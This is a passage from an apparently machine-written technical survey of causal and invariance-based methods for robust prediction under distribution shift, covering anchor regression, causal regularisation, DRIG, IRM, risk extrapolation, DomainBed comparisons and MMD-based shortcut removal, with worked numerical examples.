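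In the rain example, the anchor A could be the shop's record of how much its giveaways raised or lowered the umbrella count. If half the records have v = 0 and half have v = 1, the anchor's overall variance is 0.5. The anchor explains only the −wA term of the error, so the loss is (1 − w)² + w² + 0.5γw². At γ = 4, the best weight on the umbrellas is 0.25.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, set out the guarantee that Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved. Write MA for the shift that the anchor causes in training and δ for a new shift that acts through the same channels and is independent of the noise. The coefficients minimise the worst-case risk over all δ with

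E[δδᵀ] ≤ γ E[(MA)(MA)ᵀ]

The inequality means that, in every direction, the mean square of δ is at most γ times that of the training shift. In the rain example, setting γ = 4 covers interference with variance up to 4 × 0.5 = 2.

The proof uses the fact that, in a linear system, the prediction error is a fixed weighted sum of the noise and the shift. A shift that is independent of the noise adds the mean square of its term in this sum to the risk. If the shift is at most γ times as strong as in training, this added risk is at most γE[(P_A r)²], so the training loss equals the worst-case risk.

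The anchor may also act directly on the target or on hidden variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the causal coefficients are then no longer recoverable, but the guarantee still holds. Unlike the causal predictor, anchor regression can therefore protect against some changes to the target's equation.

### Pooled risk and risk difference

Often nobody has recorded what caused a shift. Kania and Wit need only two datasets from the same linear system, one without a shift and one in which something unknown shifted the inputs. If R₀ and R_A are a predictor's risks on these two distributions, the pooled risk and the risk difference are

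R₊(β) = R_A(β) + R₀(β)

R_Δ(β) = R_A(β) − R₀(β)

Their causal regularisation estimator minimises

½ R₊(β) + (λ/2) R_Δ(β)

The risk difference is exactly what the shift adds to the risk. By the same argument as for anchor regression, a shift at most γ times as strong adds at most γR_Δ. The worst-case risk over all such shifts is therefore

R₀(β) + γR_Δ(β) = ½ R₊(β) + ((2γ − 1)/2) R_Δ(β)

This is the estimator's objective with λ = 2γ − 1. An engineer who wants protection against shifts twice as strong as the one in the data should set λ to 3.

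The risk difference can also be written as

R_Δ(β) = (β − β_PA)ᵀ G_Δ (β − β_PA)

where β_PA holds the causal coefficients and G_Δ is the difference between the two datasets' matrices of average products of the inputs. The penalty is therefore zero at the causal coefficients and never negative, as long as nothing shifts the target directly.

At λ = 0 the estimator is least squares on the pooled data. As λ grows, it approaches the causal Dantzig, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published separately in 2019. The causal Dantzig relies on the causal predictor's error having the same covariance with each input in both datasets. This gives the equations G_Δβ = Z_Δ, where Z_Δ is the change in the average products of the inputs and the target. If the shift varies the inputs in every direction, the only solution is the causal coefficients.

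In the rain example, only the umbrellas shift, so the equations fix the weight on umbrellas at zero but leave the weight on pressure undetermined. Kania and Wit's estimator does determine it, because the pooled risk still affects the estimate at every finite λ and leads to a weight of 1 on pressure.

Kania and Wit write that causal models get the best guarantees "by sacrificing in-sample risk performance", and their subtitle calls this a trade-off. Increasing λ raises the pooled risk and enlarges the set of shifts that the guarantee covers.

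### The path from least squares to the causal predictor

With training environments v = 0 and v = 1, the pooled risk is 2(1 − w)² + 3w² and the risk difference is w². The weight on the umbrellas that minimises the objective is

w = 1/(2 + (1 + λ)/2)

| Predictor | Covers v up to | Weight on umbrellas | Risk at v = 0 | Risk at v = 2 | Risk at v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, unshifted data only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
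| λ = 0 (pooled least squares) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 2.12 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| λ = 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| λ = 19 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Causal (limit of large λ) | Any value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The λ = 3 predictor has risk 0.625 + v/16, which is 0.625 without interference and 0.75 at v = 2. The predictors in the first and last rows both have risk 1 at v = 2. The guarantee for λ = 3 extends only to v = 2, but the predictor has lower risk than the causal predictor until v reaches 6.

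But every row below the first has a higher risk at v = 0. Lowering w from 0.5 to 0.25 steadily reduces the risk at v = 2 and raises it at v = 0, and no other linear predictor does better on both. So the trade-off is fundamental here, and λ selects a point on it. The forecaster accepts a much smaller increase in risk at v = 0 than the causal predictor would bring, but the guarantee holds only up to a stated limit.

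Ridge regression penalises the squared weights on all inputs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that this penalty is optimal when independent measurement errors may affect the inputs. In the rain example, the risk difference w² is a ridge penalty on the umbrella weight alone, whereas ordinary ridge regression would also shrink the weight on pressure. Causal regularisation uses the comparison between environments to determine which weight to shrink.

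### Choosing the penalty

To set λ directly, the engineer must know how strong future shifts could be. When this is unknown, Kania and Wit propose choosing λ by cross-validation. They fit the model on part of the data with several values of λ and keep the value with the smallest absolute risk difference on the rest. They prove that, with enough data, this value does as well by that measure as one chosen with full knowledge of the two distributions.

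That measure gives no weight to ID risk. In the rain example, cross-validation with plenty of data would select the largest λ available, even for a forecaster who is sure that v will stay below 2 and would do better with λ = 3. With little data, it often selects a smaller λ because the causal Dantzig estimates become very noisy.

Stronger guarantees also require more data. For normally distributed data, Kania and Wit bound the gap between the estimated and true worst-case risk by a term proportional to γ and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Doubling the strength of the shifts covered therefore requires about four times as much data for the same precision.

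The estimator was tested on gene activity in yeast, using 262 measurements without gene deletions and 1,479 measurements that each followed the deletion of a different gene. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of ten others. The deletion data were divided into 25 parts, and each test held out a different part. Causal regularisation had a lower risk than the causal Dantzig in all 25 tests.

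In a second test, they predicted demand from prices at the Fulton fish market in New York. They trained on stormy and fair Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays and tested on Wednesdays. Causal regularisation again had a lower risk than the causal Dantzig, in all 1,000 random resamples of the Wednesday data. The resamples reuse the same Wednesdays, so they provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate tests would.

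The results support stopping short of the causal end of the path. But neither test included ordinary least squares, so the results don't show whether moving away from it improved predictions.

### Robustness without a causal model

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops most of these assumptions. Both datasets may contain shifts, the target may shift too, and the data-generating process may be nonlinear or differ between the environments. The predictor is still linear in its coefficients, but its inputs can include nonlinear functions of the original measurements. The main remaining assumption is that all variables have finite second moments.

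Without the old assumptions, the risk difference may have no minimum. Suppose pressure varies more in the first environment and umbrellas vary more in the second. The difference then rises without limit as some weights change and falls without limit as others do. Berarducci and colleagues find the point where it is flat, which again solves G_Δβ = Z_Δ, and reverse the sign of the falling directions. Every move that changes the risk difference then adds to the penalty. They write the result as R_Δ⁺ and minimise

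½ R₊(β) + (γ/2) R_Δ⁺(β)

They prove that this equals the worst-case risk over a set of distributions with bounded second moments. The bound is half the sum of the two training environments' moment matrices plus γ/2 times the sign-corrected difference between them. The proof needs no causal model because the squared-error risk of a linear predictor depends only on second moments.

The user still has to judge whether a future environment falls inside that set. A forecaster who has a causal model can translate "the shop may give away twice as many umbrellas" into a limit on v. A bound on second moments is harder to interpret in practice without such a model.

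In the more general setting, the most robust predictor need not be the causal one. Suppose the second environment has extra rain T, unrelated to pressure, with variance t, and umbrella use still responds to all the rain. The risk difference is (1 − w)²t, which is lowest at w = 1. The most stable predictor therefore uses the umbrella count alone and has risk 1 however much T varies, while the causal predictor has risk 1 + t. In a simulated example with a hidden common cause and a shift in the target, Berarducci and colleagues found that the coefficients approached (0.44, −0.92) rather than the causal values of (1, 0).

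They prove that the limit is causal if the environments differ enough in every input direction and two further conditions hold. First, the average of the target given its direct causes must be linear and the same in every environment. Second, the average product of each input and the causal predictor's error must be the same in every environment. The extra rain breaks the second condition because it raises the average product of the umbrella count and the causal predictor's error from 1 to 1 + t.

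### Tests on single cells and in a light tunnel

Berarducci and colleagues then compared their method with least squares on measurements of gene activity in single human retinal cells. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others. One training environment contained 11,485 cells without a targeted intervention, and the other contained 1,120 cells in which experimenters had intervened on one of four input genes. The test data came from 417 other interventions.

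With all the training cells, cross-validation chose γ = 1.93, and least squares had the lower error in about 75.3 per cent of the test environments. With only 100 cells from each training environment, it chose γ = 0.28, and least squares had the lower error in 22.8 per cent.

An estimator with a worst-case guarantee can still do worse than least squares in most environments. With all the training cells, the differences were generally small, and the penalty produced larger improvements in a few environments. Someone who mainly fears a very large error might accept that trade-off, but least squares was the better choice for a typical intervention. By an approximate classification, the guarantee also covered only 198 of the 417 test environments, those inside the set for the chosen γ.

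The reversal with 100 cells is harder to interpret. Berarducci and colleagues suggest that least squares is more affected by sampling noise and that the differences between environments supply useful extra information. A penalty can also help in small samples by making the estimates less variable. Including ridge regression in the comparison would have helped to separate these effects.

The light tunnel is a laboratory device with lamps, polarisers and sensors whose causal relations are known. Berarducci and colleagues used it to try to identify the direct causes of one infrared reading. Their model had 17 inputs, five of them direct causes, and they trained it on each of the 1,378 possible pairs of 53 environments. The penalty they selected by cross-validation was positive for 857 pairs. For the others, the method was identical to least squares.

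| Average over the 857 pairs | Least squares | Causal regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of direct causes detected | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Share of other inputs correctly rejected | 0.641 | 0.681 |

On average, the method wrongly selected about 3.8 of the 12 inputs that were not direct causes, down from 4.3. This improvement was highly significant in the statistical test, but the test treated the pairs as independent even though each environment appears in many of them. The infrared reading also has no effects among the inputs, so there was no shortcut like the umbrella for least squares to exploit. The experiment measured how well the method detects causes and gives little information about how much predictive accuracy it loses.

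### More environments, or only one

An anchor can be a label for the environment, but anchor regression then misses some shifts. Berarducci and colleagues show that with two environments, the penalty depends only on the difference between the average errors in the two environments. In the rain example, the interference averages zero in both environments, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the pooled least squares solution for every γ above zero.

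Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), a method by Shen and colleagues (2026), compares risks and therefore also responds to changes in variance. It takes one environment as the reference and minimises

reference risk + γ × weighted average of (risk in each environment − reference risk)

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers additive shifts of bounded strength in the inputs and the target, in directions that the training environments reveal. It assumes that the reference environment has the least noise in every direction. If the two rain environments have equal weight, γ = 4 again gives the umbrellas a weight of 0.25.

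Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues study the case of a single environment. They assume that the target equals a function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of that function's value. The causal predictor's average squared error is then the same whether its prediction is high or low. Their method creates synthetic environments by keeping only the cases with predictions below some threshold. It then penalises a predictor if its average error in these environments differs from its average error overall.

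In a linear test, the target was twice the first input plus noise, and the second input was an effect of the target. The table gives the mean squared error over 20 repetitions with 2,000 training examples each.

| Test data | Ordinary training | With a very large penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2.86 | 4.01 |
| Link to the effect reversed | 9.17 | 4.03 |
| Link doubled and noise in the effect tripled | 8.93 | 4.02 |
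| Link reversed and doubled | 13.86 | 4.01 |

The penalised predictor's error was about 40 per cent higher on unshifted data and almost constant across the shifts. On each shifted test, some linear predictor that used the effect would have had a lower error than the causal predictor, but it was the causal predictor that had the lowest worst-case error across the three shifts.

The noise in this test was deliberately not normally distributed. If all the variables are jointly normal, the least-squares error is independent of the inputs, so least squares incurs no penalty and remains the best choice for every λ. In the rain example with normal noise, therefore, the method would keep the full weight of 0.5 on the umbrellas. On the retinal-cell data with several environments, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues report that combining their penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most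 settings.

### Where the guarantees stop

Methods that learn from differences between environments protect only against the kinds of shift that appear in those differences. Suppose the forecaster also counts raincoats, X3 = Y + L, where L is independent noise with variance 1, and nothing interferes with raincoats in training. A very large λ removes the weight on umbrellas but puts 0.5 on raincoats and 0.5 on pressure, because the training data contain no evidence that raincoats are also a shortcut. The risk is then 0.5 however the umbrella count changes, but it rises to 3 under a later intervention on the raincoat count with variance 10.

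Kania and Wit's guarantee covers only shifts that add something to the inputs. If rain instead starts to respond twice as strongly to pressure, the λ = 3 predictor's risk rises to 1.19, which is higher than both the guaranteed bound of 0.75 and the original mixed predictor's risk after the same change.

The proofs for anchor regression, Kania and Wit's estimator and DRIG rely on the prediction error being a fixed weighted sum of noise and shift, which is generally not true of deep networks. Suppose the interference with the umbrellas is usually 0 but is +10 or −10 with a probability of 0.5 per cent each. Its variance is 1, so a linear predictor has the same risk as under the ordinary interference at v = 1. A network, however, may behave normally on all the umbrella counts in the training data and make large errors on the rare extreme ones. If its error there is 50, those cases add 0.01 ×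 2,500 = 25 to the risk. An engineer can still train a network with the DRIG objective, but Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues caution that the linear guarantee does not then apply.

Their theory for a single environment covers nonlinear functions, but it assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the exact penalty. In practice, they trained a small neural network on simulated data with a smoothed version of the penalty. The causal function has a mean squared error of about 1 on every test set. With ordinary training, the network's error was 0.50 without a shift and 5.01 under the harshest shift. At λ = 5,000 the errors were 1.46 and 2.30, and at λ = 10,000 they were 1.67 and 2.64. The network's distance from the causal function fell from 0.70 with ordinary training to 0.41 at λ = 100, but rose to 0.80 at λ = 10,000.

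## Invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits and real images

Linear causal regularisation uses inputs such as air pressure, some of which may cause the target. A single pixel doesn't cause a photograph's label, so shrinking the weights on individual pixels makes little sense. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets a neural network build its own features from the pixels. It penalises features whose relation to the label differs between environments.

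### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The method solves a problem with two levels:

minimise over Φ and w: the sum over training environments e of R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

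Here w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The upper level minimises total risk, as ERM does. The lower level rules out any representation whose best classifier differs between environments. In the cow photographs, a Φ that keeps the background fails this test, because grass is a better sign of a cow in one country than in the other. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for the squared and logistic losses, the lower-level condition means that images with the same features have the same average label in every environment.

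This problem is hard to solve because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used a simpler version, IRMv1. The network φ now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier only multiplies it by a number w, fixed at 1:

minimise over φ: the sum over e of [ R_e(φ) + λ × (derivative of R_e(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

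The first term is the ordinary training loss. The derivative measures how scaling all the predictions up slightly would change the risk in one environment. It is zero if no rescaling would lower that risk. Setting λ to 0 gives ERM, and raising it puts more weight on the penalty.

In the rain example, pooled least squares on the environments v = 0 and v = 1 gives the umbrellas a weight of 0.4 and pressure a weight of 0.6. The derivative is −0.16 in the first environment, where larger predictions would lower the risk, and +0.16 in the second, where smaller ones would. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, but their squares do not, so IRMv1 penalises this predictor. The only linear predictors with no penalty are pressure alone, with a weight of 1, and the predictor that always outputs zero. Pressure has the lower risk, so a large λ leads to the causal predictor.

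### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which colour is an artificial shortcut. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognises every digit is right only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the resulting label in 90 per cent of cases in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment.

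Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, list these accuracies:

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Colour-blind model (grey images) | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ceiling for shape alone | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRM gained almost 50 points of accuracy in the test environment and lost almost 17 in training. Most of the drop in training accuracy follows from the design of the experiment. Colour predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time across the two training environments and shape only 75 per cent, so the most accurate classifier there follows colour whenever the two disagree. A classifier that follows colour in a fraction q of the disagreements and shape in the rest has an accuracy on new data of 75 + 10q per cent in the training environments and 75 − 65q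 per cent in the test environment. Each point above 75 in training therefore lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points, and no method that uses only shape and colour can avoid this.

The rest of the loss has other causes. ERM's 87.4 per cent is above the 85 per cent that any classifier could reach on new data, so its network must have memorised some training labels. IRM's 70.8 per cent is about four points below the highest accuracy possible from shape alone, and the colour-blind model did better than IRM in both columns. An engineer who already knew that colour was the shortcut would do better to remove it from the images than to use IRM.

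The conflict also depends on the label noise. Without the flipped labels, shape would predict the label perfectly in every environment, and ignoring colour would not reduce accuracy. Similarly, in the rain example, the causal predictor loses little accuracy when pressure almost determines the rain.

IRM's test score is optimistic. Kamath and colleagues report that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Someone deploying a model would have no labelled test environment to help them choose a network.

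### How many environments it takes

Two environments are enough to expose a shortcut that takes only two values, but a photograph's background can vary in many ways. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. Each label is +1 or −1. Invariant features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label in the same way in every environment. The means of another d features, called environmental features, also depend on the label, but differently in each environment. The learner sees only a mixture of these features, with unlimited data from each environment.

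If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best predictor based on invariant features alone when there are more than d training environments, apart from degenerate cases. If there are d or fewer environments and their means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features also meets IRM's condition and has a lower training risk, so IRM ranks it above the best invariant predictor.

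A case with two environmental features shows why. Suppose that for positive labels they have means 1 and 0.2 in one environment and 0.2 and 1 in the other, with equal variances. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has mean 1.2 in both environments, so it looks invariant and the IRM objective favours using it. In a new environment where both means are negative, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with means 1 and 1 would have revealed the problem, because the sum would have had mean 2.

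The requirement is severe for images. Several common datasets contain only four environments, and an image may have hundreds of environmental features.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that does not use the environmental features near the training data but uses them everywhere else. It matches the best invariant predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training distribution, so its IRM penalty is almost zero. By their formula, with 100 environmental features that fraction can be under four in a million, too small for any realistic training set to distinguish the two predictors. In an environment far from all the training ones, the constructed predictor behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the environmental features there point strongly enough to the opposite label, it is wrong more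 than 90 per cent of the time.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training a network would find it. The new environment must also be far from the training environments. By the same formulas, with five training environments and 100 features, the theorem guarantees agreement with ERM on about 95 per cent of inputs once the means have moved by roughly 3.4 standard deviations per feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues call such differences moderate, but they seem large. The construction also does not apply to Colored MNIST, where digits of every shape appear in both colours in all three environments. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially in this way.

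### When the penalty accepts a shortcut

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even where the original two-level problem has the right solution. They reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each equal to +1 or −1. In their example, only 10 per cent of labels disagree with the shape. Colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 75 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment.

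A predictor based on shape alone should output 0.8 for a positive shape, because that is the average label for such images in every environment. With a very large λ, IRMv1 instead learns the predictions in the last column. The other columns give the true average label, calculated from the same probabilities.

| Image | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment | IRMv1's prediction |
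|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape positive, colour positive | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Shape positive, colour negative | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

True invariance requires predicting the right average label for every kind of image, but the penalty measures only one number per environment, the effect of rescaling all the predictions together. IRMv1's predictions are slightly too high in the first row and too low in the second, and the two errors cancel exactly in both training environments. The penalty is therefore zero even though the predictions depend on colour.

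| Loss (half the squared error) | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Shape alone | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In this example IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the test, and raising λ makes it depend more on colour. Adding training environments does not help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28 per cent of the time in each. But all three predictors take their sign from the shape, so each labels 90 per cent of test images correctly. IRMv1 makes the model's confidence less reliable, which matters to a doctor who reads the output as a probability and much less to someone who needs only the label.

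Real networks showed a weaker form of the failure. When Kamath and colleagues trained them on images with these proportions, ERM and IRMv1 had about the same test loss. ERM's advantage was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM, but choosing its settings from the training environments alone would have led to a network worse than one that always outputs zero.

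Finite samples are another difficulty, because small random differences between the training sets mean that no useful predictor is exactly invariant across them. In one calculation, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of shape and colour in three environments by at most half a percentage point, and the only predictor that still satisfied the exact constraint was the one that always outputs zero. A user therefore has to choose a moderate λ, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to do so.

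They also prove that any two different training environments are enough to identify every truly invariant predictor in the two-input problem. IRM's failure on this problem therefore comes from the penalty rather than the original idea.

### Risk extrapolation and other repairs

Krueger and colleagues' method, risk extrapolation (REx), compares the risks themselves. One version minimises the highest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights sum to 1 and none is below a chosen limit. With the limit at 0, this sum is the risk in the worst training environment. A negative limit extends the trend between the environments beyond the training data.

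On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour has error rates of 10 and 20 per cent in the two training environments, and one that uses shape has 25 per cent in both. The colour classifier has the lower error both on average and in the worst environment. If the errors in the two environments are weighted by −1 and 2, the colour classifier's extrapolated error is 2 × 20 − 10 = 30 per cent, while the shape classifier's is still 25. With weights of −7 and 8, the colour classifier's extrapolated error is 90 per cent, the same as its error in the test environment.

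A second version, V-REx, was more stable in their experiments:

minimise: the sum of the training risks + β × the variance of the training risks

With two environments, the variance of the risks is a quarter of their squared difference, so V-REx penalises the same quantity as Kania and Wit's estimator. Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, a model with equal risks under three different hard interventions on each input must have the causal coefficients. Meeting this condition for a problem with 30 inputs would require 90 interventions.

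On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 71.5 per cent accuracy in training and 68.7 per cent in the test, close to IRM's scores. Both methods had their settings tuned on the test environment. V-REx did better than IRM when the training environments also differed in their mix of digits, labels or shades of colour. Even so, under strong imbalance only between 2 and 24 per cent of randomly chosen settings gave V-REx better than chance accuracy, and none did for IRM.

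Unlike IRM, REx can penalise the causal predictor when noise in the target varies between environments. Suppose the unexplained part of the rainfall, N, has variance 1 in one town and 2 in another. The causal predictor then has risks of 1 and 2, and V-REx penalises the difference. IRMv1 adds no penalty, because rescaling the predictions would not lower the risk in either town. Krueger and colleagues confirm that REx performs poorly in this setting. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to REx and similar objectives.

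*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) tests another alternative, MRI, on two versions of Colored MNIST. On one version, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both training and test, the same as assigning each label a probability of one half. MRI's best losses were 0.63 in training and 0.64 in test, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for an oracle and 0.36 and 1.44 for ERM. MRI closed about half the gap between IRMv1 and the oracle, but its training loss was still well above ERM's, which is unavoidable given how the data were designed.

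### DomainBed

Domain generalisation is the study of learning from several environments to predict in a new one. By 2020 researchers had developed dozens of methods, but had tested them with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test for comparing these methods under the same conditions.

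The first release covered nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM, and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits, are artificial. The others are PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) and DomainNet (a larger collection of the same kind). For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

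They chose among the 20 settings in three ways. The simplest uses accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Another leaves out one training environment at a time and measures accuracy on it. The last uses data from the test environment, which is cheating in practice but shows what a better selection rule might achieve.

| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM | All seven: best algorithm |
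|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Left-out training environment | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any rule. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They credit larger networks, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning, and accept that other methods might also benefit from these changes.

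The Colored MNIST scores are averages over three held-out environments, so they cannot be compared with IRM's earlier 66.9 per cent. By a rough calculation, an ideal ERM model would learn colour and score 10 per cent when the reversed environment is held out. In the other two cases it would learn shape and score 75 per cent, because colour is then unreliable in training. These three scores average 53 per cent, close to ERM's actual result.

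IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST was clear only when settings were chosen using the test environment. If ignoring colour lowers ID accuracy, selecting settings by ID accuracy will exclude the networks in which the penalty worked. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings.

Even under the most favourable selection rule, IRM's average falls to 69.0 per cent when Colored MNIST is excluded, compared with 70.7 for ERM. V-REx did little better. When Krueger and colleagues ran it on four of the datasets, using the training environments to choose settings, it scored within a point of ERM on each.

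One reason may be that these datasets contain little for an invariance penalty to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that outside Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not the true relation between image and label. Krueger and colleagues point out that if this relation is the same everywhere, there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM. In a later audit, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues similarly questioned whether such benchmarks test whether models rely on shortcuts. DomainBed's main comparison covers only OOD accuracy, so it does not show how much ID accuracy each method lost.

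### Later comparisons

Some alternatives to ERM have done better in later comparisons, though causal penalties in particular have not. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. They found that pretraining and altered training images often brought large gains over ERM, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift.

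In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues reported a similar test for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets to compare ERM with eight specialised methods, and used the training environments to choose settings. The table gives average OOD accuracy after training on several environments. The action recognition models used video, sound and motion.

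| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Model trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in speech and video | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which fits the sentiment task but understates the eight-point gain on motor faults. Their results also include three other combinations of inputs for each action dataset, making ten averages in all, and three of the specialised methods beat ERM on every one. The ranking of the methods was much less stable. One that often led in action recognition came last on motor faults, below ERM.

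None of the eight methods is IRM or REx. The three consistent winners use extra training tasks, smoother training objectives or features that hide which environment an example came from. Their success is evidence that other methods can beat well-tuned ERM in this setting, but it provides little evidence about penalties derived from causal assumptions.

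## Penalising a known shortcut in image classifiers

IRM has to infer the shortcut from differences between environments. But an engineer often suspects what the shortcut is, such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient, and may have a label for it in the training data. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) use such labels to penalise a model for depending on the shortcut, and report good performance in and out of distribution.

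### How a Waterbirds image arises

Each Waterbirds image is a bird from one photograph pasted onto a background from another. Makar and colleagues made their version from gulls and warblers on backgrounds of water or land. The label Y is the type of bird, and the auxiliary label V is the background. In their correlated training set, 90 per cent of images with a water background show a waterbird, and 90 per cent of those with a land background show a landbird. The network needs V only during training.

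Makar and colleagues assume that the bird and the background together produce the image X:

Y → X ← V

Researchers call this setting anti-causal because the input is an effect of the target. Y and V are correlated, but neither causes the other. Makar and colleagues consider shifts that change only this correlation, which may weaken, vanish or reverse. The proportion of waterbirds stays the same, and so does the way a given bird and background produce an image.

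### Reweighting and the penalty

The method first gives each training image a weight that removes the correlation:

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

Suppose there are 1,000 images, with 450 waterbirds on water, 450 landbirds on land and 50 of each mismatched combination. Each image of a common combination gets weight 0.25/0.45 = 0.56, and each image of a rare one gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. Each of the four combinations then has a total weight of 250, so bird and background are independent in the weighted data. Every combination must occur in training, because weighting cannot make up for having no images of, say, waterbirds on land.

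The second step penalises differences between the network's internal representations of images with water and with land backgrounds. It measures them by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function in a chosen class can produce. For a rich enough class, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The network estimates it from a similarity score, which is 1 for two identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart:

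MMD² = average similarity within water + average similarity within land − 2 × average similarity between water and land

If every image has the same representation, this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If all water images share one representation, all land images share another, and the two have a similarity of 0.6, the result is 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8.

The full objective applies the weights to both parts:

minimise: the sum over images of u × loss + α × (weighted MMD)²

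Without the weights, the penalty would conflict with accuracy even if the network recognised every bird. A perfect classifier would answer "waterbird" for 90 per cent of the water images and 10 per cent of the land images, so its outputs would differ between backgrounds. A classifier that gave this answer equally often on both backgrounds could be at most 60 per cent accurate on the correlated data. After reweighting, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, and the perfect classifier incurs no penalty. Makar and colleagues expect the same conflict for other penalties that ignore the correlation, including risk extrapolation.

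To choose α, they discard every network whose weighted MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then keep the best performer among the rest. This needs no data from the shifted distribution, so it avoids the selection problem that IRM had on Colored MNIST. But with only five held-out parts of the data, a network can also pass because its MMD estimate is noisy.

### When ignoring the background costs nothing

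The theory assumes that the bird affects the image only through features X*, such as the shape of the beak, and that a network could recover these features exactly from the image. When bird and background are independent, the background adds no information about the bird beyond X*. The best predictor then uses X* alone, and its risk is the same for every correlation in the set.

The background can still help a classifier on the correlated training distribution if X* leaves some doubt about the bird. Suppose 80 per cent of images show the bird clearly and the other 20 per cent are too blurred to give any clue. One classifier guesses on the blurred images, and another follows the background.

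| Images in which bird and background match | Guesses when blurred | Follows the background when blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 98% |
| 50% (no correlation) | 90% | 90% |
| 10% (reversed) | 90% | 82% |

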